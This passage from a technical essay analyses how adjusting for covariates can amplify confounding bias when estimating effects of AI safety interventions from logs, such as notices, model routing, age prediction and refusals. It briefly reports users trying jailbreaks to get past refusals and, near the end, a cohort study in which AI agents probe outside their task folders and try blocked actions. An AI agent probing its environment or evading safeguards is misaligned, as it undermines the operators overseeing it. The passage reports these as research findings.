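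Few covariates are as informative as past voting, which measures the same behaviour as the outcome, in the same people, over several elections. The nearest equivalent in the running example would be each user's harm score from several months before the notice feature existed. Account age and language would be much weaker substitutes, and an analyst who had only those would have less reason to expect that adjusting for everything would improve the estimate.

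Middleton and colleagues used a sensitivity analysis to test whether an analyst who did not know the true effect could have seen the danger in the precinct indicators. The analysis calculates how much bias a hidden confounder of a given strength would cause. A confounder with a coefficient of 0.1 on contact and 0.05 on turnout would produce a bias of 0.024 without the indicators and 0.044 with them. Voting in the 2000 general election, a recorded covariate, had coefficients of about 0.03 on contact and 0.19 on turnout after standardisation. A hidden confounder of that strength would leave a bias of roughly 0.02 without the indicators. This is close to the 0.017 found in the placebo test, so in this case the recorded covariate was a good guide to the strength of the hidden one.

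### Village councils and offsetting biases

Middleton and colleagues also looked for a case where amplification was small but adjustment still increased the bias. They used data from Indian village councils, some of which reserve the presidency for members of scheduled castes or scheduled tribes, which are officially recognized disadvantaged groups. Within each district, officials ranked the councils by the size of the disadvantaged population and reserved the presidencies above a cutoff. At later elections, they rotated the reservations to other villages.

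The original study compared villages just above and just below the cutoff, which are likely to be similar. Middleton and colleagues deliberately used all the villages instead, so that those with and without a reserved presidency would differ. They estimated the effect of reservations made in 2007 on the results of seven government programmes in 2006. As with the phone calls, the true effect is zero, because the reservations came after the results.

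For spending on water infrastructure, measured in thousands of rupees, the unadjusted estimate was 0.3. Adding district indicators moved it to −10.2. Leaving out the districts had caused a bias of +9.3, which almost exactly cancelled a hidden bias of −9.0. Adjustment removed the cancelling part, and amplification added another −1.2. Amplification thus accounts for about 11 percent of the change. (The article's text says 9 percent, using figures that do not match its table.)

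District explained only about 12 percent of the variance in whether officials had reserved a presidency. An analyst who checked this R² before adding the district indicators would have calculated an amplification factor of 1.13 and seen no reason to worry.

For IAY, a rural housing programme, the unadjusted estimate was +33.4 and the adjusted one was −34.0. The districts had contributed a bias of +63.4 and the hidden confounder −30.0, so adjusting for the districts replaced one error with another of almost the same size and the opposite sign. The hidden bias was 47 percent of the districts' bias, almost exactly the break-even point that Steiner and Kim's formula gives for offsetting biases at this R². An analyst who adjusted for the district indicators and one who didn't would both have reported large effects, but in opposite directions.

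These data are weaker evidence than the voting data. Middleton and colleagues examined seven outcomes, and the near-perfect cancellation for water was probably luck, since the unadjusted estimate had a standard error of 3.9. For three of the other programmes, adjusting for district indicators brought the estimate closer to zero.

The pattern changed when the regression also included other village characteristics, such as population and literacy. Adding district indicators then increased the bias for six of the seven programmes, though the change was larger than two standard errors only for water, where the estimate moved from 1.8 to −4.1. Whether a covariate helps can therefore depend on which others the analyst has already included, so testing covariates one at a time may mislead the analyst about the full set.

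### Class size and fertility

Nobody knows the true effect in the two remaining examples. The benchmark there is an instrumental-variable estimate, which uses only the variation in treatment that comes from the instrument. If the instrument is valid, this estimate has little bias in large samples, but its sampling error can be large.

For the Tennessee class-size effect, Ding and colleagues report an instrumental-variable benchmark of 8.73 points (standard error 2.01), an estimate of 6.00 (1.34) without adjusting for the random assignment, and 2.97 (1.84) when adjusting for it. The benchmark's 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about 4.8 to 12.7 points.

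The estimate of 6.00 is closer to the truth than the estimate of 2.97 if the true gain is above their midpoint, 4.49. The lower end of the confidence interval is just above that value, so there is reasonably good evidence that adjustment made this estimate worse. The size of the amplification is much less certain. If the true gain were 7 points, adjustment would have quadrupled the bias, from 1 point to 4, but if it were 12 points, adjustment would have increased the bias by only half, from 6 points to 9.

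Ding and colleagues' other example, from a textbook by Wooldridge, concerns education and fertility. The treatment is at least seven years of schooling, the outcome is a woman's number of living children, and the instrument is whether she was born in the first half of the year. Adjusting for the instrument changed the estimated difference from 1.77 children to 1.76, both with a standard error of 0.07. The instrumental-variable estimate was 2.47, with a standard error of 0.59.

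The half of the year in which a woman was born barely predicts her schooling. The ratio of the standard errors suggests a correlation of about 0.12, which means an R² of 1.4 percent and an amplification factor of 1.014. If the benchmark is right, a bias of 0.70 children should grow to 0.71, which fits the change from 1.77 to 1.76.

Ding and colleagues conclude that amplification is not a concern when the two analyses agree this closely. But the agreement is not evidence that either estimate is accurate. The benchmark's confidence interval, 1.31 to 3.62, contains both estimates, so both could be too small by 0.7 children, or both could be unbiased.

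## What decides who receives a safety intervention, and what the log records of it

Logged features can explain even more of the variation in who receives an AI safety intervention than random assignment explained in who got a phone message. The share can come close to 100 percent because software makes most of the decisions and usually makes the same decision when given the same input. Software responds only to its inputs, so an unrecorded cause such as intent can affect who receives the intervention only through those inputs or through people involved in the decision.

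### Logged features, hidden causes and chance

The variation in a treatment comes from logged features, hidden causes and chance. Let L, H and C be their shares of the variance, which add up to 1, and suppose the three are unrelated to each other. If a hidden cause has an effect h on the treatment and k on the outcome, then H = h², and the bias after adjusting for every logged feature is

hk/(H + C) = (k/h) × H/(H + C).

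The left side is the original bias divided by the residual treatment variation, as in the amplification factor. On the right, H/(H + C) is the share of that residual variation due to hidden causes. An analyst who learns that hidden causes explain only 1 percent of the variation in who gets an intervention therefore also needs to know how much of the other 99 percent is chance.

In a second invented example, a company routes some conversations to a more cautious model, and A is the share of a user's conversations that it routes this way. The hidden cause is the user's intent to misuse the system. Intent has an effect of 0.1 on A and 0.4 on later harm, so the bias it causes before adjustment is 0.04. Logged features explain 80 percent of the variance in A, intent explains 1 percent, and chance explains 19 percent. Logged features may also cause bias, but adjusting for them removes it, so the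 table shows only the bias from intent.

| Adjusting for | Treatment variance left | Hidden share of what is left | Bias from intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.00 | 1% | 0.04 |
| logged features | 0.20 | 5% | 0.20 |
| logged features and the random draw | 0.01 | 100% | 4.0 |
| the treatment level the system aimed for before the draw | 0.19 | 0% | 0 |

The third row could plausibly arise in practice. Experiment platforms commonly give each account a random number, switch a feature on for numbers below a cut-off, and log the number as another column. The number predicts treatment well, and because it predates the treatment, it meets the pretreatment criterion for adjustment. Once the regression includes it, two users with the same number can differ in treatment only if they differ in intent. One unit of treatment then corresponds to ten units of intent, each of which raises harm by 0.4,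 so the bias is 4.0. With a million users, the standard error would be at most about 0.01.

The bias can be at most k/h, so the limit is higher when the hidden cause barely affects the treatment. In the running example, the limit is 0.4/0.3, or 1.33. The bias approaches it only when adjustment removes nearly all the chance variation in the treatment. If the analyst in the second example adjusted away only half of that variation, the bias would be 0.38. At the limit, even a perfect record of intent would not help, because adjusting for it as well would leave no variation in the treatment. Chernozhukov and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the treatment still varies after adjustment for both the recorded and the hidden variables.

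The last row uses a different quantity from the random process, which for a yes-or-no treatment is the probability of treatment the system applied to each case, given everything it read. Intent can affect the treatment only by changing this probability, so among cases with the same probability, the random draw alone decides which are treated. A company that logs both the probability and the draw should adjust for the probability but not for the draw. A propensity score that an analyst estimates from logged features is no substitute, because it omits anything the system read that wasn't logged.

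Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, apply similar reasoning to chatbots and recommendation systems. They propose logging one response the system could have shown but didn't, and the ratio of its probability to that of the response shown. Suppose a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same request. The user's intent may well have made a refusal more likely, but once the log contains one refusal and one answer with their relative probabilities, chance decided which of the two the user saw. This makes it possible to identify the effect of refusals as the model writes them, including their usual tone and length, even with hidden confounders.

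Many hosted models return the probabilities of the words they generate. For models that don't, Athey and colleagues suggest sampling a few more responses to the same input, which is possible only if the company saved everything it originally sent to the model.

### Decisions by software

*Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) starts from the fact that an algorithm decides only from its input variables, so its decision is unrelated to the potential outcomes among cases with equal inputs. If the log contains all those inputs, H is zero and there is no hidden bias to amplify, however little chance variation remains.

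OpenAI, for example, estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to a minor from signals such as account age, typical times of use, usage patterns and the user's stated age (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). It applies extra protections if the user is probably a minor or if it is unsure. A user's true age surely affects what that user does later, but it can affect the initial decision only through the signals. An analyst who has all the signals can adjust for them and doesn't need to know anyone's true age.

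In the running example, distress can raise the number of notices only by changing what users write or how they use the app. Distress stays hidden because the data contain monthly totals instead of everything the filter read. An engineer with access to the full inputs might be able to remove much of the confounding that an analyst with only the monthly table can't.

Software with no random element, however, leaves no overlap between treated and untreated cases. Narita and Yata average the probability of treatment over a smaller and smaller neighbourhood of inputs around each case, and their exact condition for identifying the effect is that this average lies strictly between 0 and 1. With a fixed classifier threshold, only cases right at the threshold meet this condition, and threshold designs use those cases.

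A linear regression can hide this problem. Suppose a classifier's scores follow a normal distribution and every prompt with an above-average score gets a notice. The score then determines every notice, but a linear regression of notices on the score has an R² of only 0.64, because a straight line can't fit a step. A flexible model would have an R² of 1. Any effect estimated from the 36 percent of variance that the linear regression leaves unexplained depends on the assumption that harm rises linearly with the score.

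Even when the log holds all the inputs, some confounding may remain in practice. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) points out that algorithmic systems often have many inputs and that small differences in them can greatly change the probability of treatment. For example, a filter might react to one phrase that barely changes a prompt's embedding. In a propensity model built on the embedding, the filter's reaction would then look like chance. If people who use the phrase also go on to do more harm, adjusting with that model leaves some confounding in place, even though the full prompt was logged.

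Staged releases add variation unrelated to the prompt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers that block some requests to its strongest models or pass them to a less capable one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a new version of the biology classifier reached the company's own apps and platform on August 6, 2026, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI and other outside platforms to follow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company had rewritten the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses. So for a time, a harmless question about drug design could be allowed in the app but blocked on Bedrock.

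Platform and date strongly predict treatment, but they are probably not instruments. Businesses that reach a model through a cloud provider differ from people chatting in an app, and other things may have changed in the week an intervention was released. Region raises similar doubts. OpenAI introduced age prediction in the European Union later than elsewhere, and Europeans may use ChatGPT differently for unrelated reasons. Releasing an intervention to randomly chosen accounts would avoid these doubts.

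### Inputs missing from the log

Frauen and colleagues leave open whether adjusting for the prompt and the logged context is enough when a router chooses between models. As an alternative, they suggest methods that only bound the effect. The answer depends on what the router read and who is doing the analysis. If the router reads only the query, a company that stores queries has the data it needs to adjust. Outside researchers usually have much less information than the router had.

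Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes classifiers that review everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier chats, uploaded files, web search results and content from connected services. Anthropic is also adding signals of account trust to these safeguards. A research dataset of prompts and replies could contain two identical messages, only one of which went to the less capable model, with no record that a file caused the difference. The file may also reveal what the user is working on, which affects later harm.

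Different treatment of identical prompts is only weak evidence that treatment was assigned by chance, unless the rest of the context was identical too. *Natural Experiments* (2020) warns that a researcher who doesn't know how treatment was assigned can't tell random assignment from assignment that depends entirely on something unobserved.

OpenAI has added a hidden input of this kind for the most serious conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short model-written notes on earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use later when there is a serious safety concern. A user who talked last week about hurting someone may get a more cautious answer to an ordinary-looking question today. A dataset of separate conversations would include the question but not the reason for the caution.

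These summaries are rare, but they can still cause substantial bias if comparing identical prompts removes most other variation in caution. Suppose they account for 5 percent of the variation in caution among identical prompts, and chance accounts for the other 95 percent. With the coefficients of the second example, the bias would be 0.20, five times what it was before the analyst compared identical prompts.

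### How much of a refusal is chance

When the language model itself decides whether to refuse, the decision depends partly on random sampling. To measure how much, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts from two standard benchmarks to four small open models. Each model answered every prompt at four temperatures (settings that control how random its choice of words is) with five random seeds. Another language model then labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

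Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts did not get the same label in all 20 runs. At a temperature of 1.0, where only the seed varied, the range was 12.6 to 23.6 percent. Even at a temperature of zero, which should remove the randomness, labels changed for 5 to 12 percent of prompts. Larsen attributes this to small differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic and to inconsistent labelling.

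These results put a rough upper limit on C. At a temperature of 1.0, an average of 3.6 percent of Gemma 3 12B's answers to a prompt received a label other than the most common one for that prompt. Across all temperatures, the model refused 78.5 percent of the time. These figures imply that chance explains at most about 21 percent of the variance in its refusals. For Llama 3.1 8B, the limit is about 45 percent. The true shares are lower because the counts include labelling errors and switches between partial and full compliance. Every prompt in the test was harmful. In a real log with many harmless prompts, prompt content would explain more of the variance, and chance would explain less.

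The role of chance also varies by topic. About 89 percent of copyright requests had unstable labels, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed, but none of the 15 self-harm prompts did. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and the self-harm group is very small, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it holds for deployed models, a log will have the least overlap on self-harm, where an analyst of safety interventions probably most wants an estimate, and the pooled estimate would mostly reflect borderline requests.

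Even the temperature can depend on the user. Kireyev notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chat logs, comes from a site where users could change the temperature with a slider, and that the site did not record their choices. A user who raises the temperature hoping to get past a refusal changes the chance of refusal for a reason related to what they intend to do. In WildChat, another public collection, at least 99.6 percent of conversations with each model Kireyev used ran at the default settings, so this source of confounding is negligible there.

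### Decisions by reviewers and users

Narita and Yata distinguish an algorithm's recommendation from the final treatment, which a person may decide. In their example, software diagnoses a disease from an image and a doctor then chooses the treatment. Given the image, the diagnosis is unrelated to hidden causes, but the doctor's choice may be related to them because the doctor has also met the patient.

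Several safety interventions have this structure. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name someone for OpenAI to alert in a crisis. That person has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, trained reviewers review the situation and decide whether to send the alert. Treatment therefore depends on the user's choice, the contact's consent, a classifier and a reviewer's judgement.

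These steps could easily bias an estimate in opposite directions. People with someone to name may be less isolated, which would make alerts look more protective than they are. Reviewers send alerts in the worst cases, which would make alerts look harmful. Comparing only enrolled users removes the bias from enrolment but not from review, so the total bias may grow.

With age prediction, too, software decides who first receives the protections, but users' choices affect who keeps them. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adults wrongly placed in the teen version can leave it by verifying their age with a selfie or an identity document. Suppose the system misclassifies 100 adults, 40 of whom want content that the teen version restricts. If 30 of those 40 verify their age but only 15 of the other 60 do, then 67 percent of the 45 who leave want restricted content, compared with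 18 percent of the 55 who stay. The two groups would behave differently even if the protections had no effect.

Adjusting for account age and times of use would do little to correct this, because they explain how the system classified the account, not which users verified. Comparing accounts by their initial classification would keep users' choices out of the comparison, but it would measure a slightly different effect, that of placing someone in the teen version whether or not they stay.

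Anthropic's fallback between models gives users even more choices. They can turn off automatic switching, edit and resend a blocked message, or switch back to the stronger model. Organisations doing legitimate security or biology work can apply for programmes that relax some restrictions. Businesses that use the API get no automatic fallback unless they set it up. Each choice may reflect something about the user or organisation that the log doesn't record.

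### What typical log fields represent

A field's name is rarely enough to determine its role. The table gives the most likely role of some common fields and what might change it.

| Field | Set before treatment? | Likely role | What could change the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| App version | yes | near-instrument, if the feature reached versions at different times | people who rarely update may differ in risk |
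| Region | yes | near-instrument where launch dates or rules differ | a confounder if usage also differs |
| Rollout flag | yes | instrument, if a random draw set it | a confounder if staff chose the accounts |
| Model version | usually | predictor of refusals that also affects harm through its answers | post-treatment if a safety system switched the model |
| Moderation score | yes, if it covers only the prompt | confounder and strong predictor of treatment | post-treatment if it also covers the reply |
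| Past behaviour | yes | confounder and partial record of intent | post-treatment for earlier interventions; sometimes a collider |
| Prompt embedding | yes, for the first prompt | confounder that may predict treatment almost perfectly | post-treatment for later prompts |
| Earlier complaint to support | yes | possible pre-treatment collider | a confounder if complaining itself changes behaviour |
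| Later conversation length | no | post-treatment | none |

Some logs lack the most useful covariates. WildChat identifies users by a hashed IP address, so an analyst can reconstruct some of their past behaviour. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifier, so an analyst can adjust for the prompt, which strongly predicts refusal, but not for the user's history, which might have revealed intent.

A logged value may be more recent than it appears, because databases often keep only the latest value of a field. A column called "app version" might hold the version on the day of the export, after annoyed users had stopped updating. The model listed for a conversation needs similar care because, after a fallback, Anthropic leaves the less capable model selected for the rest of the conversation. The model used for the fifth message may therefore result from what happened at the second.

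*Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the router that OpenAI started testing in September 2025 as directing the sensitive parts of conversations to particular models. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that routing happens message by message and that a switch is temporary. A log with only one model field per conversation would miss such a switch or assign it to the wrong messages.

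### Fields set after treatment, and colliders

Adjusting for a post-treatment field can bias the estimate even in a perfect experiment. Suppose a company shows notices at random, and the notices reduce harm only by making conversations shorter. On standardised scales, notices change conversation length by −0.4, and length raises later harm by 0.25, so the true effect of notices on harm is −0.10. Distress is unrelated to notices, but it has an effect of 0.5 on length and 0.4 on harm.

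The simple comparison converges to the correct −0.10. Adjusting for length blocks the only path by which notices work, which by itself would move the estimate to zero. It also introduces bias, because someone who kept chatting for a long time despite a notice is probably more distressed than someone who chatted equally long without one. At equal length, a one-unit difference in notices therefore goes with a difference of 0.2/0.84 = 0.24 in distress, and the estimate becomes +0.095.

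Length is a collider in this example, a variable with two causes that become associated when an analyst holds it constant. Colliders can also predate the treatment, as complaints to customer support might. Some people complain because their work keeps triggering the filter, and others because they are hostile. Suppose filter-prone work affects the notices, with a coefficient of 0.3, but not later harm, while hostility affects later harm, with a coefficient of 0.4, but not the notices. If each has an effect of 0.5 on complaints, adjusting for complaints biases an otherwise unbiased estimate by about −0.03.

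That bias is small next to the 0.12 that a single hidden cause with effects of 0.3 and 0.4 would produce, in line with Ding and Miratrix's finding about such covariates. But it is still confounding bias, so adjusting for an instrument can amplify it. Adding app version would increase the bias to −0.09. A covariate that adds little bias on its own can therefore add more in a regression with many strong predictors of treatment.

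### Users who could not have received the intervention

A small example explains why dropping users whose app could not show a notice can amplify bias.

Suppose 50 of 100 users have an app version that can show notices. Version is unrelated to distress, so 25 users in each half are distressed. Among the users who can be shown a notice, 20 of the 25 distressed users and 10 of the other 25 see one.

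- Of the 30 users who saw a notice, 67 percent are distressed.
- Of the 20 eligible users who saw none, 25 percent are distressed.
- Of all 70 users who saw none, 43 percent are distressed.

Keeping all users gives a gap in distress of 24 percentage points between those with and without a notice. Dropping the ineligible users widens the gap to 42 points, which increases the bias by 75 percent. The filter did not sort the ineligible users, so their distress matches that of the whole population. Including them brings the untreated group closer to what it would be in an experiment. Without them, the untreated group consists only of users the filter passed over.

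*The exposure potential restriction rule revisited* tested this by simulation. The treatment multiplied the risk of the outcome by 1.30, a confounder multiplied both the chance of treatment and the risk of the outcome by 1.75, and men could not receive the treatment. The analysis ignored the confounder. When sex had no direct effect on the outcome, the estimated risk ratio was 1.45 with men included and 1.67 without them. When being male also lowered the risk of the outcome by a quarter, the estimate with men included rose to 1.81, while the estimate without them was still 1.67.

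Dropping men gave the same answer whether sex was an instrument or a confounder, because it removes every influence of sex. Similarly, the bias after adjusting for the moderation score did not depend on the score's effect on harm. When sex was an instrument, dropping men multiplied the bias by 2.3 on the log scale used for risk ratios. The linear amplification factor would be 2.1, since sex explained about 53 percent of the variance in treatment. When sex was a confounder, dropping men reduced the bias but left a good part of it.

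Hidden confounding makes it misleading to check whether ineligible users behave like eligible users who happened not to see a notice, and to keep both groups if they do. It makes an instrument look like a confounder for the same reason. In the example with 100 users, half of the ineligible group is distressed but only a quarter of the eligible untreated group is, even though users on the two kinds of version were alike to begin with.

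Users who had no chance of treatment violate overlap only if the propensity model includes the variable that made them ineligible, such as app version. If that variable isn't a confounder, the model should leave it out, and the ineligible users can serve as untreated comparisons for treated users with similar covariates. The estimate is still of the effect on people who could have received a notice.

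The same reasoning applies to cases that always receive the treatment. Dropping every prompt that a model is certain to refuse, or every account with permanent teen protections, also amounts to adjusting for whatever made the treatment certain. This adjustment is often sensible. For example, Kireyev studies only prompts with a moderation score above 0.01, and a prompt's riskiness may well affect what its author does next. Adjusting for a release schedule can't be justified in this way.

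## Two studies that estimate effects from AI logs

Kireyev estimates whether refusals make users stop writing, using logs in which a model sometimes refuses a request in one conversation and, by chance, grants the same request in another. A newer study of AI agents also uses logs rather than an experiment, but it has much less chance variation to protect it from confounding. We know enough about the covariates recorded in both studies to ask how adding another would change the estimates.

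### How the refusal study works

Each case is one conversation. The treatment A is 1 if the model refused the user's first message, as judged by another language model. The outcome Y is 1 if the user then sent another message, even an empty one. Kireyev calls each combination of model and dataset a cell and analyses each cell separately. Everyone in a cell used the same model, which avoids one kind of confounding described in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026). For example, a reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and also rate that model's answers more highly.

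The covariates are the moderation score and an embedding of 1,024 numbers that represents the first message. From these, machine-learning models predict e(X), the chance of a refusal, and g₀(X), the chance that the user would write again if the model had answered. The estimated effect on the refused conversations is the average, over the whole cell, of

[A − (1 − A) e(X)/(1 − e(X))] × [Y − g₀(X)]/p,

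where p is the share of conversations with a refusal. A refused conversation lowers the estimate if the user stopped writing, and lowers it more if g₀ was high. Answered conversations correct the errors in g₀, and they get more weight if their prompts resemble the ones the model refuses. Like the formula for binary treatments given earlier, this one is doubly robust.

Ten conversations with GPT-4-Turbo contain the same word-for-word request for a synopsis of an invented cartoon episode involving hypnosis. The model refused nine times and complied once.

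The study covers 15 models in 19 cells. Kireyev considers 13 of them precise enough to interpret, because each has at least 500 refusals, weights that don't depend on a handful of conversations, and a confidence interval no wider than 12 percentage points if all conversations are treated as independent. In seven of these cells, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who wrote again, by 2.9 to 17.4 points. In the other six, the effect was not distinguishable from zero. The intervals in the table account for repeated users or near-identical prompts, so some are wider than 12 points.

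| Cell with a significant loss | Effect in points (95% interval) | Effect from matched pairs of similar prompts | AUC | Approximate amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13b, LMSYS | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | −1.6 | 0.83 | 1.4 |
| Vicuna-33b, LMSYS | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | −12.8 | 0.87 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o, WildChat general | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | −8.0 | 0.88 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, WildChat risky | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | −2.1 | 0.90 | 1.6 |
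| GPT-4 (March 2023), WildChat risky | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | −30.6 | 0.89 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023), WildChat risky | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | −11.9 | 0.90 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024), WildChat risky | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | −3.8 | 0.92 | 1.7 |

The AUC measures how well the covariates predict refusals. It is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt has a higher predicted chance of refusal than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Across the 13 cells, the AUC ranges from 0.62 to 0.95.

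The last column is a rough conversion that does not appear in the study. It assumes that the predicted probabilities are accurate and that, on a log-odds scale, they follow normal curves of equal width for refused and answered prompts. The AUC and the share of refusals then determine R². For GPT-4, an AUC of 0.89 corresponds to an R² of only about 0.22, because the model refused just 4 percent of these prompts. Over all 13 cells, the factor ranges from about 1.03 to 2.3, which is modest for a treatment that looks so predictable.

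Adjusting for the prompt also removes a lot of confounding, because people who send risky prompts often leave early whatever the model replies. For Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted difference is only 3.1 points. The unadjusted estimate would be closer to the truth only if the true difference were above 12 points, the midpoint of the two estimates. Hidden confounding would then have to make the adjusted estimate about nine points too small, which is possible but not very plausible.

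### What remains after adjusting for the prompt

The random draw that produces a refusal happens after the model has read the prompt, so adjusting for the prompt can't remove the variation from that draw, however good the embedding is. In the running example, adjusting for app version removed most of the useful variation.

As with other software, hidden causes can affect the first reply only through the model's input. Jin and Syrgkanis consider this assumption natural for a system without memory, but it generally fails over several rounds because the user's later messages bring more of those hidden causes into the conversation. The assumption is plausible in Kireyev's study, which covers only the reply to the first message, but a refusal in the tenth reply would be much harder to analyse.

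The weak point, as with the filters described earlier, is that the model may react to wording that the embedding barely captures. Kireyev gives the example of wording typical of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. People who write jailbreaks may also be more persistent than other users.

In an invented example, the covariates explain 40 percent of the variance in refusals, the sampler 30 percent, and wording that the embedding misses the other 30 percent. Jailbreak wording accounts for 3 of those last 30 percentage points, and nothing else in the missed wording affects whether users write again. After adjustment, jailbreak wording makes up 5 percent of the remaining variance. A better embedding that captured all the harmless wording but not the jailbreak wording would raise this to 9 percent and multiply the bias by 0.60/0.33, or 1.8. Without the sampler's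 randomness, the same improvement would multiply the bias by ten. The randomness therefore limits how much a partly improved embedding can increase the bias. An embedding that captured all the wording that affects refusals would remove the bias.

The cartoon request suggests that the embedding misses something. The propensity model gave one of the refused copies a refusal probability of 0.56 and the answered copy 0.50, although the text was identical, because the two predictions came from models trained on different parts of the data. If the true probability were 0.56, nine or more refusals in ten would happen only about 3 percent of the time. The propensity model probably treats an effect of this prompt as chance. Kireyev chose this one example as an illustration, so it can't establish how common the problem is.

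The direction of any resulting bias is also uncertain. If the model recognises jailbreak wording and refuses more often, persistent users will be overrepresented among users who were refused, and the estimated loss will be too small. The estimate will be too large if the jailbreaks work, because persistent users will then be overrepresented among those who got answers.

Comparing nearly verbatim copies of a prompt avoids most of the problem, because the wording hardly differs between them. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, these pairs give a loss of 11.7 points, close to the main estimate of 13.4. For the January 2024 version, they give a loss of 3.3 points, a third of the main estimate, and the interval for the change runs from −7.2 to +0.6, which includes zero. Differences in wording that the main analysis missed could explain the gap between the two January estimates, but so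 could a real difference between people who send recycled prompts and everyone else. I would trust the main January estimate less than its place among the seven significant results suggests.

Repeated prompts are another problem. In the three largest cells, 77 to 84 percent of matched pairs came from a single IP address, so most pairs probably compare the same user at two different times. Someone who abandons a refused conversation and pastes the prompt into a new one counts as a loss, even though they never left the site.

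### What another covariate would do to the refusal estimates

When Kireyev added the date in the three largest cells, the estimates changed by at most 0.13 points and the AUC by less than 0.001. Each WildChat cell contains a single fixed version of a model. The November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo refused 8.4 percent of prompts at the start of its period and 25.4 percent four months later, but the prompts accounted for that change. The date added almost nothing to the prediction of refusals, so it could hardly amplify bias.

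Kireyev recommends adjusting for the date as standard practice, calling it "cheap insurance against drift". This is riskier if the operator tightened the refusal policy partway through the log. The date would then be a near-instrument, because it would strongly predict refusals even among identical prompts, for a reason that may have nothing to do with the users. Adjusting for it would be worthwhile only if the users had also changed enough over the same period.

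A user's earlier behaviour is a safer covariate to add. In a service without memory, it can affect the first reply only through the wording of the message, so among similar prompts it should predict few refusals and cause little amplification. It may also reveal persistence that the embedding does not capture. Reply length would be a bad covariate because it is part of the treatment. Refusals by the November 2023 version lowered the outcome by 16.6 points when they were short and 9.6 when they were long, and adjusting for length would mix that difference into the estimate.

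The best addition would be the model's refusal rate on the exact prompt, which is the treatment probability discussed earlier. An operator that still runs the old version could estimate this rate by sending each logged prompt many times and counting the refusals.

Replaying prompts has its own errors, however. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted how often an unreleased OpenAI model would misbehave by using it to regenerate the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations. Their worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for a behaviour that actually occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. They found that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay setup and the real service, not from changes in what users asked. Replaying a first message that involves no tools should be easier, but the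 system instructions and sampling settings would still have to match those of the real service.

### Sensitivity values, labels and predictable refusals

Kireyev also calculates the factor by which a hidden confounder would have to multiply the odds of refusal between two matched conversations to overturn the result, and treats a factor of 3 or more as strong. Six of the 13 cells reach 3, and the highest value is 6.34, for the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

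Two of those six are less reassuring because their losses are not significant after full adjustment. GPT-4o-mini on general WildChat traffic has a value of 4.94 for the comparison matched only on the moderation score, which gives a loss of 13.1 points. Adjusting for the embedding as well reduces the loss to 1.0 point, which is indistinguishable from zero. The content of the prompt was apparently a confounder of the required strength. Koala-13b, the other case, also reaches 3 on the score-matched comparison. Of the seven cells with significant losses, four reach a value of 3.

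The refusal labels add some error. The two language models that Kireyev used as judges agreed on 89 percent of first replies. When Kireyev used only the second judge's labels, the losses for all three GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo versions remained clear, but the loss for Vicuna-13b fell from 7.1 points to 1.8 and was no longer significant.

The models with the strictest safeguards are the hardest to study. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68 percent of its risky prompts, and nearly half of the prompts had a predicted refusal probability above 0.9. Before adjustment, refused users were about 16 percentage points less likely to write again. After adjustment, the gap was 24.5 points, but it was 18.0 points when Kireyev dropped prompts with probabilities outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. Kireyev attributes the 24.5-point estimate to an outcome model that had to extrapolate from very few answered prompts. Bias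 amplification could produce the same pattern, because chance has little effect on whether the model refuses when refusal is nearly certain. These estimates cannot separate the two explanations.

### A cost of refusing, not harm prevented

The outcome in this study captures a downside of refusals for the operator. It doesn't directly measure whether refusals prevent harm, and it's not clear that a user who keeps writing is a good sign. Among users who sent a non-empty message after a refusal, 58 percent repeated or rephrased the refused request and about 20 percent tried jailbreak tactics, compared with 6.5 percent who tried them after an answered request. The only sizeable positive estimate was for GPT-3.5-turbo on risky prompts, where 41 percent of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model try again, and it often then produced what it had refused.

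An analyst could keep the design but use later harm as the outcome. The sampler would protect that estimate in the same way. But intent probably affects later harm much more than it affects whether someone sends another message, so missing the same wording would cause a larger bias.

### The agent cohort

Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, borrow the cohort design that epidemiologists used to study smoking. They followed 200 AI agents, built on nine language models from five developers, as each completed the same 18 data-analysis tasks, for a total of 3,600. The exposure was curiosity, which they define as opening a file in the task folder that the task did not need. The outcome was probing, which includes looking outside the folder, inspecting the machine, or trying something the environment blocked. Curiosity occurred in 23 percent of tasks and probing in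 18 percent.

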